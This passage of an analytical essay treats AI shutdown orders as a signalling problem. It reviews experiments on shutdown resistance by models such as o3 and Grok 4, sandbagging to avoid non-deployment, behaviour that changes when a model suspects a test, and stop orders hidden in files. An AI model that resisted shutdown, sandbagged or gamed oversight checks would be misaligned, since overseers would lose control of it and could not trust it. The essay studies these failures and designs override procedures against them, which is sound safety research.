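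An operator who is honest only because exaggeration is hard to plan may become less honest with experience, or with an AI assistant to draft the orders. An operator who dislikes lying is more likely to stay honest.

### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight language models as senders, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The experiment used 200 numbers for each combination of model, bias and instructions, and produced 39,569 messages.

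Informativeness here ranges from 0, when a message is unrelated to the number, to 1, when it fully reveals the number. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Credible intervals | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
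| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models reported the true number plus their bias, much like level-1 human players. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

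Some of the models could use the equilibrium strategy. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models did so in at most 0.5% of theirs. A prompt can therefore change how open the reasoning models are, so their openness gives little assurance to a receiver who cannot see the prompt.

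People may also need a numerical scale to correct for exaggeration. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' confidence game often overstated its confidence, but it could report only "high" or "low", so users had no number to adjust. A yes-or-no stop order from one AI agent to another is more like that game than like one with a numerical scale.

When a human orders an AI agent to stop, the model is the receiver, and there is little evidence about how models behave in that role. The receiver in *Truthful AI Advisors* is a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would trust a biased sender too much. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether language models reproduce, amplify or weaken human biases in communication. Research on commitment is also at an early stage.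 *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) notes that work on language models has rarely explored information design, the field that includes Bayesian persuasion.

### Promises that bind some of the time

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people can make themselves believed by adopting a binding rule. The 384 players were undergraduates at New York University. Each kept one role, sender or receiver, for 25 paid rounds and changed partners between rounds. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour.

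The sender first announced a rule, such as "always say red for a red ball, and say red for half of the blue ones". After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly revise the rule. The computer then used the announced rule with a fixed probability (20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group) and the revised one otherwise. Both players knew this probability, which measures how committed the sender was. Senders could say anything in half of the groups, while in the rest they could withhold the colour but not misstate it.

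When senders could lie, more commitment should make their messages more informative. A sender who is free to revise always says "red", so the receiver learns nothing. A fully committed sender does best with the rule quoted above, which leaves the receiver just willing to guess red. At 80% commitment, the sender should announce a stricter rule, saying "red" for only three-eighths of blue balls, to offset the revisions the receiver expects.

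Senders broadly behaved as the theory predicts. In the 80% group, the correlation between the ball and a rational receiver's guess would have been 0.43 under the announced rules and 0.02 under the revised ones, compared with theoretical values of about 0.60 and 0. When senders could not lie, the correlation would have been higher under the revised rules (0.99) than under the announced ones (0.83), as predicted, because a sender who has drawn a red ball wants to prove it. Receivers paid more attention to the announced rule when it was more likely to bind. Many did not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they reacted to information in a consistent direction.

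A plausible cause of the shortfall from 0.60 to 0.43 is what Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*: they found a group of senders who behaved as if their promises would not bind. Such a sender announces "red" for every ball and so gives the receiver no reason to believe it. An operator who made the same mistake would publish a rule to stop jobs whenever harm exceeds its own threshold of 0.2. The agent, whose threshold is 0.7, would ignore that rule, although it would have followed one set at 0.4. With full commitment, senders who could not lie conveyed more information than senders who could, although the theory predicts no difference. Requiring evidence with a stop order may therefore be more reliable than expecting operators to design good promises.

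The same operator may be only partly committed to its rule. If the rule binds in only 80% of cases, and the operator otherwise orders a stop whenever it wants one, the threshold has to rise from 0.40 to about 0.48 to persuade the same agent. If the rule binds in less than 64% of cases, no threshold persuades the agent. The corresponding limit in the urn game is 50%.

Fréchette and colleagues also ran a treatment, described in a supplement, in which receivers needed to be 75% sure of red before guessing it. Senders chose more informative rules for these receivers. This supports the idea that a stubborn agent can make a committed operator more careful.

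### From secret numbers to stop orders

Receivers rely less on a sender whose interests are further from their own, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to shutdown. It held in several places, with different payoffs and ranges of numbers. The amount of excess trust is a poorer guide. In Cai and Wang's 31-round session, 50 points were worth a dollar, so believing too much cost receivers only about 12 cents a round compared with ignoring every message. That gave them little reason to work out a better response.

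Receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment did not become warier over the 31 rounds, although they learned the secret number after each one. Experience had more effect in an earlier experiment that Cai and Wang discuss, by Blume, DeJong and colleagues (2001), where senders revealed less over time and receivers became less gullible. That experiment lasted 60 rounds, players met each opponent about ten times, and everyone saw a summary of how other pairs had played. An AI agent with access to thousands of logged shutdown orders is closer to that setting, if the logs also show how much harm each shutdown prevented.

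Repeated contact can also make senders more honest. In a second version of Wang and colleagues' experiment, the same two players stayed together for the whole session. At a bias of 2, the correlation between the true number and the message was around 0.5, compared with 0.34 when partners changed. An operator who works with the same agent every night might therefore exaggerate less than one who works with it only once.

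No receiver in these experiments risked being excluded from later rounds by following a message. A permanent shutdown order would add that risk for an agent that values future work. In Cai and Wang's game, the best and worst results of a single round differ by 184 points. If following a message had meant missing three later rounds, a receiver earning the usual 65.7 points a round would have lost 197 points, more than the receiver could have gained by following any message about the secret number.

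## Shutdown instructions given to language models

Language models, which sent the messages in the cheap-talk experiments, receive them in shutdown tests. A model gets an order to stop partway through a job, and researchers record whether it complies. Researchers do not give the model a payoff table, so its stopping threshold is unknown. They can only vary the order and the job and see how compliance changes.

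### An order during a maths test

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a set of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down, leaving the problems unfinished. The model could interfere with the shutdown, which would work only if the model left it alone.

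With no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 model prevented it in 79 of 100 runs. Schlatter and colleagues then told each model to allow itself to be shut down. Three models, all from OpenAI's reasoning series, still prevented some shutdowns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed shutdown in every run once they had the instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models did so even without it.

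The full study, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the study's results for the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, these models resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. With the instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction explicitly applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the instruction also took priority over "literally any other instruction".

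That last change only ranked stopping the computer above the task, and gave Grok 4 no new information about why anyone would want to stop it.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that the models they tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was moved to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank these instructions above a user's messages. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports the same effect for most models in the full study, which ran more than 100,000 trials, and that some models resisted in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

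When the shutdown instruction was in the user's message, the models' stated reason for ignoring it was often that the developer's instructions ranked higher. That does not explain why they resisted more when the shutdown instruction was one of the developer's instructions.

Schlatter and colleagues also looked for signs of self-preservation. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" in the instruction reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, increased resistance in every model they tested. They think the models probably recognised the warning as fiction because it was so unrealistic.

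### Was the instruction ambiguous?

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation: the user had given two incompatible instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which took priority. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
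|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown notice | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown outranks everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means that a newer model replaces Gemini | 100% |
| No clarified instruction, but the order comes after the task | 100% |

These figures are not comparable with Palisade's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than immediate compliance, even a brief look around the computer, as a failure, while Palisade counted only successful interference. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

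Palisade's researchers reply that ambiguity cannot fully explain the resistance. Some models resisted even when the instruction explicitly gave shutdown priority, and moving the instruction to the system prompt made resistance more common, which ambiguity does not explain. In its reasoning, Gemini had referred to how easy the problems were, as if this made the set-up suspicious, but Palisade found that using harder problems made almost no difference.

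Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearest wordings in their own test and found them less effective than their own wording. One difference is that their wording told the model to keep requesting problems until the shutdown came. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently in an attempt to comply, so some of the ambiguity was about how to obey.

An independent replication supports both sides. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week research sprint ran o4-mini 100 times in Palisade's test with the shutdown instruction in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4%. It never resisted with instructions modelled on DeepMind's, although 100 runs cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. Palisade has since repeated its test with a robot, and in simulated trials an explicit instruction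 again reduced resistance without eliminating it.

A similar confusion has produced other alarming results. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied a test in which models deliberately scored badly after reading that high scorers would not be deployed. When they clarified what the user wanted, the share of runs with low scores fell from about 60% to 4% for DeepSeek R1 and from 32% to zero for o3.

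But obeying a clear instruction doesn't show that a model was confused before. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the model may work out that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. The DeepMind side replied that this reasoning is less worrying when the goal comes from the prompt, because the prompt can also limit it. In both accounts, the conflict with the unfinished task drives the behaviour. Neither requires the model to value its own survival, and Palisade acknowledges, in a statement quoted in The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, that it has no robust explanation.

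### Signed orders and newer models

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues describe a method for adding a stop order to any recorded job. They cut the recording at some point, insert the order and ask a model to respond. They used 50 jobs from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent). Seven models each received six versions of the order at ten points in every job, for 63,000 tests.

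When told to shut down, the models could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from the trusted operator. Non-compliance was rare, at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. It was far more common in a smaller set of tests with no signature and no trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues also hid an order in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response was to ignore it.

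| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-chat, signed | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench, signed | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench, unsigned | Stops after 32 hidden orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
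| Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The low rates do not prove that newer models have stopped resisting. These models had a simple command for stopping, whereas Palisade's models could comply only by letting the shutdown happen. Biyani and colleagues also point out that they test only how a model responds to an order it has already received, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score perfectly.

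Some of the remaining failures are clerical errors. On SWE-chat, nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses accepted the shutdown order but used the command to postpone shutdown.

### Evidence, task or habit

A language model might treat a shutdown order as evidence, as the agent in the signalling models does. It might instead weigh the order against its task without inferring anything from it, or follow a habit from training.

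The hidden orders show that models draw inferences about the sender. These orders were worded like a human overseer's request for an emergency halt. When the same words arrived as an ordinary unsigned order on Terminal-Bench, the models complied 96.9% of the time. When the words were inside a file or query result, the models stopped in 64 of 224 cases, or 29%. Models that refused a genuine order often doubted its source too. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses described the order as suspicious.

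Doubt about the sender's identity is only part of the signalling problem. In the yes-or-no model, the agent knows who sent the order but still has to estimate the harm behind it. Biyani and colleagues found that some language models verified the signature and carried on anyway. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all responses there.

Several results suggest that compliance depends on the value of finishing the task. Gemini always complied when the order came after the maths problems. In all three ShutdownMod collections, models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply with this order 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. In the yes-or-no model, cancelling the task reduces the agent's threshold *a* to almost nothing, so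 the order needs to convey very little harm for the agent to comply. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% near the start of a job to 6.1% near the end, when it had less left to do. But on Terminal-Bench, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer late orders suspicious.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) also found that models prioritize finishing the task over a stop signal that a server sends during the job. But the OpenAI models it tested rarely detected the signal, while Gemini detected it and stopped. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks and found that even capable ones often kept working from outdated assumptions after the user changed or withdrew a request. Making an order more credible would not help when a model overlooks it or loses track of it, because the model has not doubted the order.

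The argument that models avoid shutdown out of habit begins with a comment under the post by Schlatter and colleagues. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and the commenter suspected that the models act as if they were still being graded this way. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that the model earned points for solving the problems unless it received a shutdown notice, after which it earned points only for shutting down. With this prompt, four versions of OpenAI's models each avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs. Adding a line much like Palisade's "never run again" warning raised the maximum to 2. One of the four, o3, never avoided shutdown under either prompt. The results for two of the others are weaker evidence because the commenter had refined the prompt on those models.

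ShutdownMod also reports signs of habit. One order to stop included a notice that the job had used 95% of its budget, and some models treated this as a deadline and hurried to finish. In 77% of non-compliant responses in the unsigned tests, the model kept working without refusing or postponing the shutdown.

Obedience can also be habitual. Gemini stopped every time under DeepMind's clearest instruction, although the task was harmless and the order gave no evidence of harm. This looks more like an agent bound to obey than one persuaded by the order. A request can itself change what an agent prefers to do, regardless of what it reveals about the facts. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who drops something when asked even though he would rather eat it.

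In ShutdownMod, another AI model labeled the reasons that models gave for their actions. Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels do not establish why a model acted as it did. On SWE-bench, 52% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

### Orders that look like tests

A model may also comply or resist because it thinks the order is not real. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that in a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. When Gemini was instructed to comply, it failed much less often, but 89% of those failures included such reasoning. In a comment, they compare the set-up to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it safely.

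In the yes-or-no model, an order has less effect on an agent that suspects it is a test. Suppose the agent with a threshold of 0.5 normally expects harm of 0.6 after an order. If it assigns probability *s* to the order being a test with no harm to prevent, the expected harm falls to 0.6(1 − *s*), and the agent carries on once *s* exceeds one-sixth.

Suspicion of being tested has the opposite effect if the model believes the test grades obedience. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted a statement into the reasoning of 17 models that an evaluation was under way. The share of harmful requests that the models handled safely rose by an average of 33 percentage points, and from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B. Schlatter and colleagues cite an Anthropic study with a similar pattern, in which models did more to preserve themselves when their reasoning described the situation as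 real. Fan and colleagues did not test shutdown, but their result shows how much such a belief can change behaviour. The effect of suspicion on a model's response to a stop order therefore depends on whether the model thinks the test rewards ingenuity or obedience.

Models can register that they are being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models it studied, simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity.

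The shutdown order itself may make a model suspect that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The real developer sessions scored 0.43 on average before the shutdown exchange and 0.79 with it. The benchmark tasks scored above 0.9 even before the order. The scores are only a rough guide, because the judges also gave transcripts from actual use an average of 0.81, and the tested models may have judged differently. Non-compliance was not consistently higher or lower in the real sessions than on SWE-bench.

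### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In the signalling models, an order's meaning depends on when the operator sends orders, but none of these experiments varied this. The database migration could be adapted to do so. Among the files it reads for the job, the agent could find a log of 60 past stop orders, with the state of the records after each one. A careful operator's log would show slight damage in 45 cases and bad damage in 15. A careless operator's log would show slight damage in 15 cases, bad damage in 5 and sound records in the other 40. As in the original example, a new order would then imply an expected 14.5 hours of repair if it came from the careful operator and 4.8 if it came from the careless one.

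Every shutdown order would carry a valid signature. The experimenters would vary the stated value of finishing the task (2, 10 or 20 hours of work) separately from the order's wording and position.

| If the model mainly… | Changing the log | Raising the value of finishing | Changing the wording or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats the order as evidence | matters at 10 hours, but not at 2 or 20 | makes it stop less often | has little effect |
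| weighs the order against the task | has no effect | makes it stop less often | may change the order's weight |
| follows a habit | has no effect | has little effect | has a large effect |

Another group of runs would replace the shutdown order with a monitor's report that implies the same 14.5 hours of harm. If a model stops for the order but ignores the report, it is responding to the instruction to stop rather than to the information it conveys.

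The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already used this approach of changing one factor at a time. Its paper *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes more than 600,000 runs with 23 models, which varied 12 features of the situation independently. About half of the changes in behaviour came from features that affected a model's incentives, such as a conflict between its goals and its operators', and the other half came from features such as clearer instructions. Language models may likewise combine inference with habit, in proportions that differ between models.

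An experiment would need a separate control for the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that researchers can directly manipulate the internal signals associated with this suspicion. An experimenter could raise or lower the suspicion while leaving the shutdown order and the log unchanged.

The experiment would have to be large because current models rarely disobey. Detecting a rise in non-compliance from 1.4% to 2.8% with 80% power takes about 1,600 independent runs per condition, and more if many runs use the same job. ShutdownMod ran each model 3,000 times on each collection. If the log turned out to have no effect, an operator would not make that model more obedient by sending orders more selectively.

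## Designing an override procedure the agent can interpret

A company may want a stop order to work like the stop button beside an escalator, so that the agent stops without interpreting the order or estimating the harm that prompted it. Several researchers have designed such agents by changing what the agents prefer.

### Orders as triggers

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that show why ordinary preferences can lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. The theorems apply to agents that satisfy some mild-looking conditions. Agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed try to keep it unpressed, and agents that prefer it pressed try to get it pressed. Agents discriminating enough to be useful often have one of these preferences. Patient agents will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient they are,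 the larger the loss they will accept.

A designer who wants to rule out such behaviour has to make the agent violate at least one of the conditions. One proposal is to give the agent preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would have no preference between finishing the database migration at dawn and shutting down at two in the morning. This is a *preferential gap* rather than indifference, because the agent can still lack a preference after one option improves, whereas any small bonus for finishing would make an indifferent agent want to finish. An agent with these preferences has no stopping threshold, so an order doesn't have to imply any particular level of harm. The agent has no reason to block the order, but its designers still have to make it stop when the order arrives.

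Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent chooses among the possible lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses the longer run 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the maximum possible in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

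Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead ranks five objectives: waiting for the principal's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. It weights them far enough apart that waiting always scores higher than acting without waiting. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without waiting lowers the agent's total by 2 × 7 = 14 points, because its score on the first objective falls from +1 to −1. Telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task can make up at most 2 × 4 + 3 + 2 × 1 = 13 points, and the agent cannot gain on the second objective because waiting already keeps the switch usable.

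The proof depends on these weights, not on the agent's beliefs, so it holds even if the principal makes mistakes. If training only approximates the objectives, the chance of a violation has an upper limit that grows in proportion to the errors. But an agent that always waits may do no good. To prove that the principal benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that the principal stops the agent whenever stopping has the higher expected value, and that shutdown is not itself harmful on average.

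*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* ranks the stop command above every task. A large finite bonus for obeying would not achieve this. If obeying is worth 100 hours of work to the agent and each remaining job is worth 10, eleven jobs outweigh the order. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the agent couldn't choose between them. The paper's agent therefore compares its options first by whether they follow the current instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

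It makes sense to rank a stop command first because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. A rule such as "do not kill" is harder to rank first. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that followed the rule literally might refuse to drive.

### What built-in obedience costs

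Thorstad argues that agents with no preference about how long they run ("neutral" agents) have a high *safety tax*, meaning that they give up a lot of performance for safety. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the longer run offered 100 coins and the shorter one offered 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5. It would still get the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares each run only with others of the same length.

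Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and he reads their design as a compromise. The loss also occurs only when the agent can change how long it runs. In the migration, the operator sets the schedule, so an agent that doesn't try to extend it loses nothing. An agent that had to renew its own server lease every week to complete a year's work would lose a great deal, unless someone else renewed it.

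Nayebi's design has a different drawback. The warehouse robot would have to ask about every retrieval, including those from sound shelves. If it truthfully reported the bracket's condition each time, it would average 0.7 × 430 − 100 = 201 per retrieval, compared with 271 if it asked only about damaged brackets and the operator understood why.

Thornley also requires that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, but this requirement could keep an agent from reporting a danger. The robot might not mention a damaged bracket, for example, because the warning would lead the operator to stop it. Thorstad drops the requirement from his version of the problem because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when continuing would lead to catastrophe.

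Thorstad also suggests that an agent might stop because a human's request is a credible signal that something terrible may happen, especially if people can express how worried they are. Such a signal can matter even if disasters are rare. If one stop order in a thousand prevents a loss of 10,000 hours, that possibility alone adds 10 hours to the expected harm, which equals the migration agent's whole threshold. But a biased principal has a reason to exaggerate its worry, so the suggestion works only while orders stay informative.

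Trigger designs are most attractive where one company trains the agent, runs it and has made sure that it can stop safely. They don't help an operator who needs to stop another company's agent, or a software supplier that can only ask a hospital to stop using a program. Existing models also don't respond as reliably as a trigger should, since Biyani and colleagues found that none of the seven they tested complied in every scenario. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* leaves implementing its ranking to future work.

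Even a perfect shutdown trigger has to distinguish genuine orders from fake ones. In the tests where orders were unsigned, the models that obeyed genuine orders most reliably were also the easiest to stop with fake orders hidden in files.

### A procedure for orders that the agent will weigh

Suppose the operator's threshold is 0.2 and the agent's is 0.58. In the yes-or-no model, an order implies an average harm of 0.6, so the agent obeys by a margin of only 0.02. A procedure for the migration could protect that margin as follows:

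1. The operator sends the order "stop" and cites a published criterion, such as more than one record in a hundred failing a test.
2. A second person looks at the evidence and countersigns.
3. The system checks both signatures before the agent sees the order, and logs the order with its reason and evidence.
4. The agent finishes the record it is copying, stops, and reports what it knows.
5. If the agent is still working after two minutes, a separate system cuts off its access to the database.
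6. The next day, an engineer compares the copied records with the logged reason and adds the result to a log that later agents can read.

#### A separate channel for enforced halts

The fifth step works regardless of what the agent believes. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) takes the same approach from industrial control, where emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and reactor shutdown rods are outside the process they stop. OpenAI designed its Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and uses it alongside the systems that monitor its models for misalignment.

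Apart from the engineering, the main drawback of an enforced halt is the damage that stopping abruptly can do. This damage also affects how the agent interprets requests. Suppose the operator enforces a halt only when harm exceeds 0.9, because cutting off the agent in the middle of a record does so much damage. In those cases, ignoring the request makes no difference because the halt follows anyway. The agent's choice matters only when harm is between 0.2 and 0.9, where harm averages 0.55. This is below the agent's threshold of 0.58, so the agent ignores the request.

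The operator could promise to enforce every request the agent ignores, but would be reluctant to do so when the harm is mild. A stricter criterion for requesting a stop is easier to maintain. If the operator requests a stop only when harm exceeds 0.3, the average harm in the range that matters is 0.6, and the agent complies.

#### One order with fixed wording

The procedure has a single order because graded orders are credible only when the bias between the parties' interests is small. Parties with closer interests could add a "pause". A single order conveys less detail, so an agent has to stop completely for a moderate fault when it could have slowed down instead.

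Fixed wording keeps a stop order separate from other notices. In Biyani and colleagues' tests without signatures, models failed to comply with an emergency halt request in 0.9% of cases on SWE-bench and 3.1% on Terminal-Bench. When the stop instruction came with a token budget warning, the rates were 20.6% and 31.1%. A company should therefore send budget warnings and stop orders as separate messages.

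#### Published criteria

As the results on commitment showed, a criterion changes what the agent can infer from an order only if the operator is bound to follow it. For this pair, raising the operator's threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the average harm that prompts an order from 0.60 to 0.65, which widens the agent's margin from 0.02 to 0.07. The operator's average gain falls only slightly, from 0.320 to 0.315 per job.

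Publishing the criterion carries another risk. If an agent wants to keep working and knows that the operator will stop it when more than one record in a hundred fails, it could keep bad records out of the test sample. The operator, not the agent, should draw the sample, and should not tell the agent beforehand which records will be tested.

#### A reason that someone can check

An operator can build a reputation with later agents only if someone checks its past orders. If the operator logs a reason for each order, an engineer can compare that reason with the facts, though this takes some staff time. In an emergency, the operator could send a short code with the order and log the full explanation afterwards.

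A reason that the agent cannot check may not help at the time. One order in ShutdownMod cited a production emergency with an incident number. Kimi K3 failed to comply with it in 7.4% of cases on SWE-chat, and models that resisted it usually questioned whether it was authentic. The order could instead link to the incident record or a sample of corrupted data.

A dispute in June 2026 shows why the reason for an order matters to organisations too. As *The Law of Stop* recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic complied but contested the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known. Because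 the order had legal force, compliance did not depend on whether Anthropic found it convincing, but an order without that force would have had to rely on its reason alone.

#### A second signature

A second signatory, like the duty officer with a higher threshold, can have the same effect as a binding rule. If this person sees the evidence and would stop the job only when harm exceeds 0.3, every order with both signatures implies harm above 0.3. A fee for each order would also make the operator more selective, but the operator would have to pay it even for justified orders.

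Requiring two signatures also reduces false alarms, but it means more delay and more missed faults. Suppose the two people's errors are independent. If each wrongly sees damage on 10% of sound nights, both do so on only 1%. But if each recognises 95% of serious faults, both recognise only about 90%.

The escalator button has the opposite design, since anyone present may press it. *The Law of Stop* describes two ways it can fail. For more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. But an unnecessary press can injure people who are riding safely. Requiring a second signature prevents some unnecessary stops but makes it more likely that a necessary one never happens. A company could therefore require two signatures for a request but let one person trigger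 an enforced halt and explain it afterwards.

The agent also has to know that the signatures are genuine. In the signed tests by Biyani and colleagues, models could choose whether to check them. Most responses on Terminal-Bench that called an order suspicious came from Qwen, and few of them had used the check. The procedure therefore verifies signatures automatically, although this cannot help if someone steals the signing key.

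#### A way for the agent to report what it knows

The File Deletion Game showed how much two parties can gain from a one-word message, and the damaged shelf example showed that a question alone can fail as a warning. The agent should therefore be able to state a fact, such as "the bracket has partly collapsed", both before it receives any order and when it stops.

Truthfulness alone does not guarantee a useful report. In Nayebi's design, the agent earns its full honesty score if it says nothing false, even if it stays silent. An agent that shares the principal's interests would still volunteer what it knows to help improve the result, but a biased agent could choose true statements that reveal little. The procedure should therefore include specific questions, such as which record the agent was copying and what errors it has seen.

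The agent should send its report while stopping, not instead of stopping. In ShutdownMod, Kimi verified one shutdown order but postponed the shutdown, explaining that its fix was complete but unsubmitted. That was useful information, and Kimi could have given it while stopping. If the operator grants extra time for such claims, an agent whose goal is to finish has a reason to make one on every job. The operator could limit any extension to a few minutes and check the claim later.

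The operator also has to watch what the agent does, not just what it reports. On SWE-chat, 70.5% of non-compliant responses openly postponed or refused the shutdown. On SWE-bench, only 17% did, and most of the rest simply issued the next command for the task.

### How many drills an order can survive

A company may want to rehearse its procedure. Thorstad endorses the suggestion that developers give agents ample experience of shutdown requests in training. But if the agent cannot tell a drill from a real order, each drill changes what the agent can infer from an order.

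Suppose the thresholds are still 0.2 and 0.58, and the operator chooses jobs for drills without regard to harm. The average harm behind a real order is 0.6, and the average behind a drill is 0.5. If a share *d* of all orders are drills, the expected harm after an order is

0.6(1 − *d*) + 0.5*d* = 0.6 − 0.1*d*.

The agent obeys as long as this is at least 0.58, so *d*, the share of orders that are drills, can be no more than 0.2. Above that limit, the agent ignores every order, including the real ones.

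In this model, the operator wants to stop 80% of jobs, so the limit allows a drill on one job in six. Real emergencies are usually much rarer. If they occur once a year and the company holds a drill every quarter, four-fifths of its shutdown orders are drills.

The calculation assumes that stopping costs the agent as much in a drill as in a real emergency. It loses the finished job, worth 0.58, and avoids an average harm of 0.5, for a net loss of 0.08. More generally, if each drill costs the agent *k* and its margin on real orders is *g*, it obeys when

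*g*(1 − *d*) ≥ *kd*.

The margin is 0.02 for an unrestricted order and 0.07 under the 0.3 criterion. The table shows the largest share of orders that can be drills in each case.

| Type of drill | Agent's loss per drill | No criterion | 0.3 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop of a job chosen at random | 0.08 | 20% | 47% |
| Full stop of a job known to be sound | 0.58 | 3% | 11% |
| Short pause, after which the job resumes | 0.01 | 67% | 88% |
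| Rehearsal that costs the agent nothing | 0 | No limit | No limit |

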